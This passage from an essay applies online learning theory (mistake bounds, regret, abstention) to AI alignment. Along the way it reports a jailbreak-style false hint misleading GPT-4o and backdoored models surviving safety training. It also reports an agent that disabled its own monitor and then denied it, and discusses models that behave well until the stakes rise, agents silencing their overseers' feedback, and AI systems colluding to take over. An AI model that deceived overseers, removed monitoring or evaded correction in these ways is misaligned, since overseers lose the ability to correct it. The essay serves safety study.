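Spelda and Stritecky call this safety symmetry, because it applies to attackers as well as responsible users. An attacker who cannot reconstruct the class of safe responses does not know exactly what to attack, so attempts to break the model's training have unpredictable results. They think this favours the defence, because responsible users still benefit from the developer's testing and repairs. They therefore also recommend secrecy. Developers could collect the public's preferences openly, then use them to generate a second, private set of safe responses for training.

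Spelda and Stritecky's experiment consists of a few single prompts, in which the restricted request is to explain what can be learned from the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension. The preferred safe answer is a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper about the impossibility of an efficient learner that commits to a bound. When Spelda and Stritecky named the paper in the prompt, GPT-4o gave a different answer, which they also judged safe. When they attached the paper, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both began with the preferred sentence, as predicted, and the technique also worked on two reasoning models. When they gave GPT-4o a false hint that an efficient learner *can* commit to a bound, its answer agreed with the hint.

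The hardness results give the argument less support than it needs. They concern programs that must work for every class, so a particular class can still be easy. Spelda and Stritecky describe how to construct a hard class of safe responses by following Manurangsi and Rubinstein's proof, but they give no evidence that real developers' training produces such a class. The theorem they rely on assumes the randomised form of ETH, although some of Manurangsi's later results could replace it.

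A user does not need d to predict a model's behaviour, either. A user who wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers to a certain kind of request can send it 1,000 such requests and count the harmful answers. Because the dimension d describes the worst sequence of situations for the best learner, even its exact value would help little in predicting those 1,000 answers.

The number of errors in this model does not measure harm. GPT-4o's first answer differed from the preferred sentence but was still safe. An attacker needs only one harmful answer and does not have to know how many tokens will differ from the safe one. The false hint, for example, misled the model without any estimate of d. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that attacks remain possible. They expect attackers to have trouble only with steering a model towards the exact opposite of a preferred response, and most attackers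 would accept less than that.

The experiment does not measure a mistake bound. Spelda and Stritecky set the bound for the preferred sentence at 13 by counting along its tokens. But a class with dimension 13 has at least 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, members, and a class containing only one sentence has dimension 0. Their prediction of "at least 13" came true because the models' answers began with that sentence and so were at least as long. The prompts do show that a model can quote a sentence from a document it has been given.

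### Learners that can only fit past data

Developers cannot list the candidates or compute their dimensions, but they can train a model to fit the data they have. Theorists represent this ability as an oracle, a procedure that takes a set of situations with answers and returns some candidate that fits them all, or reports that none does. The learner can get information about the class of candidates only by calling the oracle.

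The simplest such learner is Consistent, which made up to 1,023 errors on the spending limits although d is only ten. Earlier work had given learners that make at most 2<sup>O(d)</sup> errors with about as many oracle calls. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) proves that for some classes, every such learner makes at least on the order of 2<sup>d</sup> errors. With d = 10, that is on the order of 1,000 errors instead of ten.

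The lower bound holds for randomised learners and for any finite number of oracle calls, even if the learner can query the oracle with made-up situations and answers. If the oracle accepts only the real data from earlier rounds, the lower bound for deterministic learners rises to the order of 3<sup>d</sup>, or about 59,000 for d = 10.

More computation cannot compensate for not knowing which situations are coming. If the adversary announces all T situations in advance, the exponential cost disappears. The learner can then work out every pattern of answers that the class allows on the list, even with a weaker oracle that only reports whether some candidate fits:

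1. It starts with the first situation and asks the oracle which answers are possible.
2. For each pattern found so far, it adds the next situation and asks whether "buy" fits and whether "ask" fits.
3. Once it has covered the whole list, it runs the halving algorithm or the Standard Optimal Algorithm on the patterns.

The number of patterns grows only as T<sup>v</sup>, where v is the VC dimension, so the learner needs on the order of T<sup>v+1</sup> calls. For spending limits and 1,000 different prices, that is about a million calls, after which the earlier upper bound of nine errors applies.

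The learner loses this advantage if it makes too few calls. Attias and colleagues show that it needs at least on the order of T calls to the weaker oracle to learn at all, and a similar number to the stronger oracle to avoid an exponential number of errors. For some classes, a learner that randomises needs fewer. One such class is thresholds on an ordering the learner does not know in advance, which would apply if the owner's limit were a cutoff in an unfamiliar ranking of items. Here, on the order of log T calls to the stronger oracle are enough on average, and the number of errors is also of order log T.

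A developer who retrains a model on every correction so far, and deploys whatever fits, is using something like the stronger oracle. Even with every correction retained, the worst case is still exponential in d. Real training may do better, because it does not return the most misleading candidate that fits. That advantage would have to come from which candidates training tends to produce, and the oracle model is deliberately defined without assumptions about this.

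### Why networks need a margin

The simplest artificial neuron is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If its only input is the price, a single unit can represent any real-valued spending limit, so d is infinite. It is also infinite for larger networks of such units.

A margin assumption stops the adversary from choosing prices ever closer to the owner's limit. Suppose the limit can still be any real number from $0 to $1,023, but no price ever comes within $10 of it. When a price divides the range of limits still possible, the agent assumes the limit is in the wider part. This agent makes at most five errors, because each error leaves less than half of the previous range, and no price can divide a range narrower than $20.

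*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) extends this to multilayer networks of threshold units. They scale the inputs so that every situation lies within distance 1 of the origin. The margin γ is the smallest distance between any situation and the boundary at which a unit in the first layer changes its output. They show that a positive γ is enough to make the number of errors finite, and that in some cases the number is finite only if γ is positive.

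It is enough because each situation must be at least γ from every first-layer boundary, so no boundary can lie between two situations less than 2γ apart. The first-layer units therefore give the same outputs for both situations, and so does the rest of the network. A learner can store every situation on which it erred, together with the right answer, and reuse that answer for anything closer than 2γ. Each new error must then be at least 2γ from all the stored situations, and with n inputs, at most (1 + 1/γ)<sup>n</sup> points that far apart fit in the space. For two inputs and γ = 0.1, the limit is 121 errors.

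The exponent n makes this bound useless for large inputs, and Daniely and colleagues prove that for some networks, every learner can be made to err about 1/(γ√n)<sup>n</sup> times. With 100 inputs and γ = 0.05, this is about 2<sup>100</sup>, or more than 10<sup>30</sup> errors. If every unit in every layer has a margin of γ, the bound is about (log Y)/γ<sup>O(L)</sup>, where Y is the number of possible outputs and L is the number of layers. This no longer depends on the number of inputs, but it still grows exponentially with depth. An owner cannot confirm such a margin from past data, because it must also hold in future situations.

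Deeper networks are harder to learn, even when the output is a number and the overseer reveals it exactly. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) shows that a learner can master several kinds of one-layer networks with finitely many errors. When the output function can be inverted, each revealed output gives a linear equation for the weights, and n independent equations determine n weights. With two or more layers, no learner can guarantee a finite number of errors, even if the network has only a few neurons.

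Networks on real computers form a finite class, because each weight has a limited number of bits. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2<sup>16 billion</sup> settings, so d is at most 16 billion. That limit is far too high to be useful, and no computer could run the halving algorithm on so many candidates.

### Corrections that gradient descent undoes

The halving algorithm never restores a limit it has ruled out, and the margin learner never discards a stored situation. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the weights after an error in the direction that would have reduced it, without checking whether the new weights still fit earlier corrections.

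Suppose the office agent stores a single number, its estimate of the owner's limit, and buys anything priced up to it. After each error, it moves the estimate $10 in the right direction. The owner's limit is $300 and the estimate has reached $305. The agent wrongly buys a $303 item, so the estimate drops to $295. It then asks about a $298 item that it should have bought, and the estimate returns to $305. An adversary can alternate these two items forever, and the agent will err every time, even though the owner's answers are all consistent with a $300 limit.

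Smaller steps avoid this but make learning slow. With steps of $1 and a starting estimate of $512, the agent makes at most 512 errors. But if her limit is $0, she may have to correct the agent 512 times about the same $1 item, which the halving algorithm would get right after one correction.

A learner can undo earlier corrections and still have a finite mistake bound if some other quantity improves with every error. The Perceptron, which takes a gradient step after each error, is the classic example. Suppose every situation is a vector of length at most 1 and some correct set of weights, also of length 1, separates the two answers with a margin of γ. The Perceptron starts with all weights at zero and, after each error, adds or subtracts the situation's vector. Each step increases the overlap between its weights and the correct ones by at least γ, and increases the squared length of its weights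 by at most 1. After M errors, the overlap is at least Mγ and the length is at most √M. The overlap cannot exceed the length, so M is at most 1/γ<sup>2</sup>.

This bound does not depend on the number of inputs, but it can be loose. In one example, no price comes within $10 of the owner's limit, and the Perceptron's inputs are a constant and the price divided by $1,023. The bound is then about 42,000 errors, compared with five for the agent that tracks the possible limits. The proof also requires a single layer of adjustable weights. In a deeper network, a step that reduces one error does not necessarily bring the weights closer to any fixed correct setting.

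Experiments show that further training can make language models lose behaviour that developers have trained into them. Spelda and Stritecky describe work by Qi and colleagues from 2024, in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples turned safe models into poorly restricted ones. Harmless examples could also weaken the models' refusals, even though nobody was telling the models that those refusals had been wrong.

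A correction can also fail to change the behaviour it targets. In another 2024 study that Spelda and Stritecky cite, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained unsafe behaviour into models and found that it persisted through later safety training. An overseer could mistake such a model for one that has converged, because its errors stop in the situations she checks.

Both kinds of experiment compare a model before and after further training, and neither yields a mistake bound. To test such a bound directly, a researcher would have to specify the intended rule in advance, correct the model after each error, and keep returning to earlier situations to see whether old errors come back. Spelda and Stritecky's prompts do not test a bound either, because no correction followed any answer.

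### Christiano's case for gradient descent

Christiano nevertheless expects networks trained by gradient descent to satisfy something like an online bound. His essay on *low stakes alignment*, which concerns settings where no handful of decisions matters much, considers a system that keeps training on the decisions it actually faces. When the situations change, it may behave badly until further training lets it adapt. He hopes the total loss from this bad behaviour grows only like √T over T decisions, so that a hundredfold increase in decisions would raise it tenfold.

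Gradient descent provably achieves such a bound when the loss is convex, which means roughly that the loss surface is a single bowl with no separate valleys to get stuck in. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the proof does not apply. Christiano gives three reasons for expecting a similar result all the same:

- If gradient descent fails to find the best weights, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. The useful comparison is with the best model that training can find, and he thinks the argument for low regret against that model is heuristic but seems valid.
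- Any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. That is most of what the regret bound needs.
- The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and he would change his mind if new evidence pointed the other way.

Even where the convex theorem applies, it limits loss, not the number of errors. If the loss of the agent with the $10 steps is the number of dollars by which its estimate falls on the wrong side of the price, that loss is convex. For 10,000 rounds and a range of $1,023, the standard theory recommends a step of about $10, and the theorem then limits the total regret to about $102,000. The agent alternates between $303 and $298, losing $2 and $3 in turn, or $25,000 in all. That total is well within the limit, but the agent makes 10,000 errors.

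This suits Christiano's purpose better than it would suit a mistake bound. If each error costs only a few dollars, an owner may not care how many there are. His argument also assumes at first that the training objective measures the real value of each decision. He acknowledges that nobody can compute that value, because some consequences take years to appear.

Christiano's first reason depends on how good the best learnable model is. Suppose that no training examples would lead the office agent to include delivery charges. The best model that training can find then ignores them too, so the agent could have no regret against that model and still make the same error on every item priced from $261 to $300. His second reason is meant to exclude this case, but it requires that someone has already found an alignment method that makes the intended behaviour easy to learn.

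## What a bound on the number of errors says about one catastrophic error

A mistake bound counts every error as one, whether the agent asks a needless question or burns the office down. An owner who wants a limit on harm has to multiply the bound by the harm that the worst single error could do:

total harm ≤ M × c,

where M is the mistake bound and c is the greatest harm from one error. Suppose her firm can absorb a loss of $100,000. If the agent makes at most ten errors, the firm survives as long as no single error costs more than $10,000. For 1,000 copies of the agent, with updates every five hours and audits of 1 per cent of decisions, the limit was 51,000 expected errors, so each could cost no more than about $2. If one error could ruin the firm, even a bound of one error would promise her nothing.

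The product can also overstate the harm. Suppose a wrong purchase costs the owner the amount by which it exceeds her limit. The office agent makes at most ten errors, and the worst costs $512, so the product is $5,120. But when the halving algorithm wrongly buys an item, the overspend is never more than the number of limits that remain possible afterwards. At most 512 remain after the first error, 256 after the second, and so on, so the total is at most 512 + 256 + … + 1, or $1,023. The total is lower than the product because the agent's errors get smaller as it learns. This reasoning doesn't apply to errors that break the law or destroy the building, because the tenth such error does as much damage as the first.

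An error often creates only a risk of catastrophe. If each error has probability q of causing one, then M errors cause one with probability at most Mq, which is 10 per cent for ten errors and q = 0.01. Low regret gives far less protection. If an agent's errors grow like √T, it makes 100 errors in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. Its error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but with the same q, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 63 per cent to over 99.99 per cent. Plaut and colleagues point out that the usual goal of low average regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. They instead multiply the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so that good rounds can't offset a disastrous one.

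### When the learner has to guess

After a year of $5 purchases, the office agent had 1,019 possible limits left, 424 that allowed a $600 item and 595 that didn't. Suppose the office is a clinic, the item is a part for its vaccine refrigerator, and the agent has to decide alone. Skipping the part ruins the vaccines if the owner's limit is $700, while buying it overdraws the account and closes the clinic if her limit is $50.

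Let p be the probability that the agent buys. The agent has seen the same prices and answers whichever limit is real, so p is the same in both cases. It errs with probability 1 − p if the limit is $700 and with probability p if the limit is $50. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. The argument holds for every learner, however much it can compute, whenever two candidates fit all the feedback but disagree about a dangerous situation. Another thousand approvals of $5 items would not help, because both candidates predict them.

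A low mistake bound does not prevent a catastrophic error. In the catalogue of a million items with exactly one forbidden, d is 1. Suppose the forbidden item is a heater with a wiring fault. The agent that buys everything until the first objection makes only one error, which is buying the heater, and the heater causes a fire.

If the agent knows in advance that only wrong purchases are dangerous, it can skip each item until the owner confirms that the item is permitted, so it never buys the heater. In the worst case, it wrongly skips each of the other 999,999 items once. The owner trades one catastrophic error for almost a million harmless ones, which may be worthwhile. She can't make that trade at the clinic, because neither action is safe there.

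Random situations greatly reduced the number of errors elsewhere, but Plaut and colleagues prove that they do not reduce it to zero. Their example is the class of price bands, whose VC dimension is only 2, with every price drawn uniformly from the whole range, the mildest case of smoothed inputs. With feedback after every round, a learner can keep its expected number of errors in a million rounds to at most about 29. Yet even if the agent can ask the owner before acting, the probability of at least one error approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, provided that the agent asks in a share of the rounds that shrinks to zero.

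The proof relies on a narrow permitted band where the agent is unlikely to look. We can divide the range into 100,000 equal sections, each about a cent wide, and choose one at random as the permitted band. The agent encounters a million prices and may ask about 1,000 of them.

- Its questions cover at most 1,000 sections, so they miss the band with probability at least 99 per cent.
- About ten of the million prices fall inside the band. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 22,000.
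- If the questions have missed the band, the agent can treat every other section as forbidden, in which case it errs when a price lands in the band. Or it can guess that some section is permitted, and the guess is right at most once in 99,000 times.

The agent therefore errs at least once with a probability of about 99 per cent. In this model it learns only from its questions, but correcting it after every purchase would not solve the problem. Until a price falls inside the band, the agent could learn from corrections only which prices lie outside it, and it has to be right the first time a price falls inside.

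### Dangerous cases on which every candidate agrees

These arguments apply only when the candidates disagree. Every limit on the office agent's list is below $1,024, so every candidate forbids buying a $50,000 machine. An agent that follows a unanimous vote will therefore never buy one, even if it has learned nothing and whatever an adversary does.

A developer could use this in two ways. The first is to choose a class whose members all treat irreversible actions alike, even if they differ about pens and toner. The second is to settle the disagreements in harmless situations first. For example, an approval at $300 and an objection at $301 leave the agent with only one possible limit. Christiano hopes for something like the first. He thinks a model need not reproduce the intended behaviour exactly if it stays well away from anything irreversible, and that learning to do this may not be much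 harder than learning the task.

All 1,024 candidates can agree and still be wrong, because each one is only a spending limit. If the owner also wants the agent never to buy from a certain supplier, they may all approve a purchase from that supplier. The guarantee also applies only to learners that follow the candidates still on their list, and a neural network trained by gradient descent may act like none of them in a new situation.

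### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Another response is to study cases where M × c stays small, such as Christiano's low-stakes setting, in which only the average over a long period matters.

Formally, let U<sub>t</sub>(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y in round t and behaves as an aligned system would in every later round. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of output can make to U<sub>t</sub> in any round. Let L be the latency, so that developers can train the system on everything up to round t before it decides in round t + L. The goal is for the system's total utility over T rounds to come within

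O(ρ · L · √T)

of an aligned model's.

Suppose the worst decision costs $5 and the system updates after every round. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most $500 over 10,000 decisions and $5,000 over a million, so the maximum average loss per decision falls from 5 cents to half a cent. Latency can make the bound uninformative. T decisions can never lose more than ρT in total, so the bound adds information only once T exceeds L<sup>2</sup>. For the 1,000 copies that make 5,000 decisions between updates, that takes 25 million decisions, or almost three years. A large ρ is a bigger problem. If one decision can destroy everything of value, the bound on the total loss is many times greater than the value of everything that could be lost.

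Within these limits, developers don't have to foresee the situations their system will meet, because the losses while it adapts to a new kind of situation are assumed to be small. They still have to judge its decisions correctly, so that training rewards the right ones. Christiano chose this setting to isolate that difficulty, not because he expects losses to be this small in the real world.

He also warns that low stakes do not make a setting safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even there, things can gradually get worse if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing. The owner who forgot the $40 delivery charge is a small example. Her agent never exceeds her real limit by more than $40 on any order, and she approves every order, but over 10,000 purchases the excess comes to about $8,000. Neither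 a mistake bound nor a regret bound would reveal this, because both rely on her answers.

### Errors that stop the corrections

Every guarantee so far assumes that corrections continue after an error. Suppose the office agent also tidies the owner's inbox and files the bank's spending alerts under junk. She stops seeing the purchases, so she stops objecting to them. This counts as one error in the theory, but the latency in Christiano's formula is now infinite. Like the frozen agent, the office agent could repeat the same wrong purchase for as long as it runs.

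If each error has a 1 per cent chance of cutting off the feedback in this way, an agent that needs ten errors to learn the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of losing the feedback first. An agent that needs 500 errors will almost certainly lose it. A small mistake bound is therefore valuable here even if each error seems minor.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its agents removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. The company had not determined whether its agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. The difference matters little to the correction loop at first, because an overseer can't correct an error she doesn't hear about.

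The remedy for other dangerous cases applies in principle. If every candidate behaviour leaves the feedback channel alone, the agent has nothing to learn about it by trial and error. But it is hard to specify which actions leave the channel alone. "Do not touch the alerts" is a clear rule, but changing the owner's phone number with the bank or replacing the email program can also silence the alerts. Christiano describes this as the harder problem that remains once retraining has dealt with ordinary changes in the data. In this problem, the situation changes and the model fails by dismantling the mechanism that would have corrected it.

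### Good behaviour until the stakes rise

The adversary in a mistake-bound proof places errors at the worst moments. For most systems this is only a device for the proof, but Christiano describes two ways a learner's errors could really come at the worst time. He calls both outlandish and says he does not know whether anything like them could happen.

In the first case, a developer searches through many possible models and keeps those that do well in training. A model can do well because it is suited to the task, or because it has something like a survival instinct and recognises that models survive by performing well. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve puzzles. The humans come to care about many other things, and if they learned that their answers affected the outside world, some might give a wrong answer on purpose to escape. A model like this performs well as long as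 its survival depends on it, and may change abruptly when there is another way to survive.

The second case is a learner that weighs hypotheses by how well they have predicted. Some hypotheses agree with the truth about nearly everything so far and differ from it only later. Christiano's example is the hypothesis that the world is a computer simulation, which predicts an ordinary world until the simulation stops. Ordinary evidence can't lower its probability relative to the truth, so if the two start out equally likely, they are still equally likely after 10,000 observations. A learner that expects the simulation to end in a few minutes may behave very strangely.

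Both are cases of the clinic's problem. The honest candidate and the treacherous one disagree only in situations that are unsafe to test, so safe tests can't tell them apart.

Christiano proposes to keep correcting the learner. If it predicts that the simulation will end and the simulation continues, the learner shifts its belief. If a model misbehaves when the stakes rise, the selection process penalizes it relative to the honest model. Suppose the honest candidate holds a thousandth of the learner's initial weight, and the learner follows the weighted majority and discards every candidate that proves wrong. Each error removes at least half of the remaining weight, so the learner makes at most nine errors before the honest candidate prevails. The guarantee fails if the search never found an honest candidate, or if the learner gave it almost no weight. It also assumes that someone is still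 there to correct the learner after each error.

### Whether the first critical attempt must succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would be left to correct a learner after a catastrophic error. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system so capable that it kills everyone if it is not aligned. He writes that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but can't learn from an error that kills them all. He does not think the problem is unsolvable in principle, and expects that with unlimited retries, researchers would find out within a century which ideas work.

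Yudkowsky's argument about training is close to the forced-error argument. Developers can't correct a lethally dangerous system by running it and seeing whether its outputs kill them. All the corrections have to come from safer conditions, so the intended behaviour must carry over to dangerous conditions in which the system has never received feedback. Yudkowsky expects much to go wrong in the transfer. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked, and a problem that developers suppressed at one level of capability may return at the next. His example is a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it, when the system already has a reason to hide them.

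In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed. But he says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano rejects that claim because researchers already have toy models of alignment failures and can study deception before it becomes dangerous. He also denies that developers face one drastic leap. He argues that they train systems continuously as capability rises, so each system differs only a little from the last one they corrected.

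The accusation is only partly fair to the essay, which says outright that weaker systems provide information. A commenter on *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later post in the same dispute, concludes that Yudkowsky's list mostly keeps the two claims separate, though not always. The two men disagree about how much the information from weaker systems is worth. In learning-theory terms, they disagree about whether the candidates that survive safe testing still differ in the dangerous cases. A mistake bound can't settle this, since it is the same whether or not they differ.

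It is also unclear whether experiments can settle the disagreement in time. In a comment addressed to Christiano, Yudkowsky (2016) worried that the difference between their views might not be testable before the critical stage. If simple learning systems showed faults, Christiano might expect better prediction to fix them, and Yudkowsky would reply that the world might end first. Christiano concedes a related problem in his own essay. People usually fix technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the failures that would force them to solve it may come too late.

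Joe Carlsmith notes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that a sip from a new bottle of water is, in a sense, a critical attempt, because a person who died from poisoned water couldn't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about it because poison is very unlikely. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first critical attempt, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. Carlsmith's main concern is therefore that safe conditions may not resemble the dangerous ones closely enough, for instance because the AI systems are working against the tests.

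Carlsmith places the first critical attempt at the point where AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Until then, people can catch a system attempting a takeover and learn from it, but afterwards they depend entirely on the system's motives. He thinks the world might avoid ever giving a single system such an advantage if power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving, and he urges people to work towards that.

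More recent defenders of the incremental view rely on how AI has developed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the expectation that alignment must succeed on the first try has been waning, because companies have released many successive models and experimented throughout. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues there that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as their models develop. Another researcher, Garriga-Alonso, writes that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, because the capital required will keep any new model from gaining a decisive advantage.

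Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is less confident. In a June 2026 interview that Tom Reed summarised for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he says the companies' plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI surpasses human level. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, an essay on LessWrong, extends the point to every plan, theoretical or experimental, because each has a stage at which the crucial feedback is missing and its designers have to hope that their solution generalises. The essay proposes making these steps in the dark much smaller.

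Smaller steps in capability make catastrophe much less likely only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps rises. Suppose one large jump carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If developers divide it into 100 steps with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, the total risk is still 9.5 per cent. If the risk per step is 0.01 per cent, the total is 1 per cent. The risk per step would fall fast enough if feedback at each level of capability resolved the dangerous disagreements at the next level before they could do harm. Releases since Yudkowsky's essay show that developers can learn from failures that leave them in charge. They are weaker evidence about failures that would not leave developers in charge, because no release so far has tested those.

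### Surviving a few badly timed errors

Christiano sees three ways to deal with a learner that may err at any time. Researchers can look for an alternative to supervised learning, understand supervised learning well enough to control when it errs, or build systems that tolerate a small number of errors at the worst moments. He considers the third by far the least demanding. He argues that it has another benefit, because a design that fails under badly timed errors often has a flaw its designers have not noticed, such as training data that misses the important cases.

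His proposal uses two AI systems and a human judge to control a robot. For each decision, one system proposes an action. If the other system, the critic, challenges it, the two argue and the judge decides who is right.

| What happens | Proposer's payoff | Critic's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The critic does not challenge | 1 | 0 |
| The critic challenges and the judge backs the proposer | 1 | −1 |
| The critic challenges and the judge backs the critic | −1 | 1 |

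Let R be an upper bound on how far either system's total payoff falls short of what the intended strategy would have earned. The proposer could always suggest a good action and defend it, so it can lose only about R arguments. The critic misses out on a point each time it lets a bad action pass, so it can do this only about R times. The number of bad actions the robot takes and the number of arguments the judge hears are therefore each at most on the order of R, however many decisions there are.

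That is still an ordinary bound on errors, and one of the R bad actions could be the catastrophe. Christiano turns it into a guarantee about each decision by giving the critic many chances to challenge the same proposal, one after another, each with its own payoff. Suppose R is 20 and the critic gets 21 chances. If it never objects to a bad action, it forgoes 21 points on that action alone, more than its guarantee allows. So it has to object at least once, and the robot does not take the action.

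Christiano explains why this is more than an accounting trick by treating the critic as a large group of models, with one drawn at random each time the critic has a chance to object. A regret bound of 20 roughly means that at least 5 per cent of the group behave sensibly. The rest may be mistaken or waiting for an opportunity to do damage. Drawing one sensible model is enough, because it will object. Twenty draws include at least one with a probability of 64 per cent, and 59 draws raise this to 95 per cent.

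The scheme takes a lot of work because the critic has to examine every decision about R times, and it stops working if R grows too fast. For general reinforcement learning, regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes. With N decisions and R chances each, there are RN episodes, so R = √(RN), which gives R = N. The judge would then have to hear as many arguments as there are decisions. Christiano accepts that the scheme depends on regret growing more slowly and gives reasons to hope it will, such as a clear margin between good actions and the bad ones that matter. A constant bound, like the Littlestone dimension in the realizable setting, would be enough. To save effort, the critic could first check whether an action would do irreversible damage, and evaluate its quality in detail only some of the time.

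Even a small constant is hard to use, because nobody can observe how much of it is left. Christiano expects R to be large before training and perhaps very small afterwards. But the bound does not limit when errors occur, and in a later discussion he agreed that any regret left over from training can be incurred at any time after deployment. He said that using it all up in advance would be extremely infeasible, because developers do not know the exact bound and would have to find every possible mistake. A developer who sets R at 20 is estimating it, and the number of chances the critic needs depends on that estimate.

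The proposal also requires that for every seriously bad action, the critic can find an argument that would convince the judge. Either system might instead win by manipulating the judge. Christiano adds further pairs of AI systems to watch for manipulative arguments, each safer or weaker than the pair it watches, until the last pair is simple enough for the judge to check unaided.

Carlsmith identifies a danger in relying on AI systems to restrain each other. This arrangement can prevent one system from taking over alone, but the systems together may then have the power to take over, and it fails if they coordinate. Developers could cut off communication between them, though he expects this to be difficult once the systems are far more capable than the people supervising them. The systems may not even need to communicate, because a war or another system's visible bid for power could give many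 of them the same reason to act at about the same time.

The critic's 21 chances have a similar weakness. In Christiano's account, repeated draws help because they come from a group with some sensible members. If every member has learned the same false rule, or is waiting for the same moment to misbehave, another 21 draws will also produce no objection.

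## Learners that ask before they act

The clinic's agent had to guess about the refrigerator part because it could not ask anyone. Suppose instead that the office agent can always buy an item, skip it, or ask the owner, who decides before the agent spends any money. An unnecessary question counted as an error in the original example, but now it only takes up the owner's time. Only wrong purchases and wrong skips still count as errors.

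The agent can avoid these errors entirely by acting without asking only when all the limits on its list of possible limits lead to the same decision. The true limit is always on the list, so that decision is always right. But the agent may have to ask many questions. If her limit is $1,023 and prices rise from $1 a dollar at a time, each answer removes only one limit, and the agent asks 1,023 times. The halving algorithm never asks and makes at most ten errors with the same list of possible limits.

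### Knowing what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh introduced this kind of learning in 2008 under the name KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner must be right whenever it acts, and is measured only by how many questions it asks. Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that such a learner needs no feedback on the rounds in which it acts alone. The owner therefore has to answer the learner's questions but never has to review what it did without her.

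For any finite class, |H| − 1 questions are enough, because each answer removes at least one candidate. According to *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010), a learner cannot do better if, however many candidates remain, some situation separates one of them from all the others. Spending limits meet this condition because some price always separates the lowest remaining limit from the rest.

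A KWIK learner that asks at most B questions can become an ordinary learner with at most B errors by guessing whenever it would have asked. The reverse does not work, because if one item in a catalogue of a million is forbidden, an ordinary learner makes one error, but a KWIK learner may have to ask 999,999 questions.

Some infinite classes need very few questions. Suppose the agent has to state the total cost of each order, which is the sum of 20 unknown unit prices, each multiplied by the quantity ordered. If the new quantities are a weighted combination of those it has already asked about, the agent can calculate the total. Otherwise it asks, which can happen at most 20 times because 20 independent orders determine all 20 prices. Random noise in the totals makes this much harder. Balsubramani reports a bound that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, is n<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>4</sup>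 for n prices and a tolerance of ε. With n = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 80 million questions.

Jessica Taylor's *Reliable prediction* (2016) recommends predictors that can detect when they might be wrong, for settings where a single wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe. But Taylor says it is hard to show that a KWIK learner exists for anything more complicated than a small set of candidates or a class of linear rules.

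### Trading errors for questions

Allowing a single error greatly reduces the number of questions. In the simplest method of Sayedi and colleagues, the office agent follows the majority of its 1,024 limits if fewer than 32 disagree, and asks otherwise. Each question removes at least 32 limits, so the agent asks at most 32 times before its first error. After an error, fewer than 32 limits remain, and the agent can ask until only one is left. It asks at most 64 questions in total, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers this to about 45.

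Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to try every floor from the bottom up. Someone with two eggs can skip floors with the first and, once it breaks, use the second to search the floors just skipped. An agent that may make k errors is like a person with k + 1 eggs.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact smallest total of errors and questions that a deterministic learner can guarantee for every class while making at most k errors. They calculate this total, the extended dimension, from a mistake tree in which the adversary also has an answer at each branching point if the learner asks. Their optimal learner acts when all remaining candidates agree, and asks when they disagree and it has no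 errors left. Otherwise, it compares the worst that could follow from a wrong purchase, a wrong skip and a question, and chooses the option with the smallest remaining total.

For 1,024 spending limits, the dimension works out as follows:

| Errors allowed | Errors and questions together, worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 to 10 | 10 |

The agent can cut its maximum number of errors from ten to five without increasing the total. Ruling out the last error adds almost a thousand questions, far more than any other step.

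That step replaces 1,023 questions with one error and 43 questions, so it is worthwhile unless the error is at least as bad as 980 questions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case in which an error carries an infinite penalty and a question does not. Questions also need a penalty, as the case of Cursor's Composer showed. If an error could be catastrophic, however, only the table's first row, with no errors, is acceptable, because an agent allowed one error may make it on the most dangerous item.

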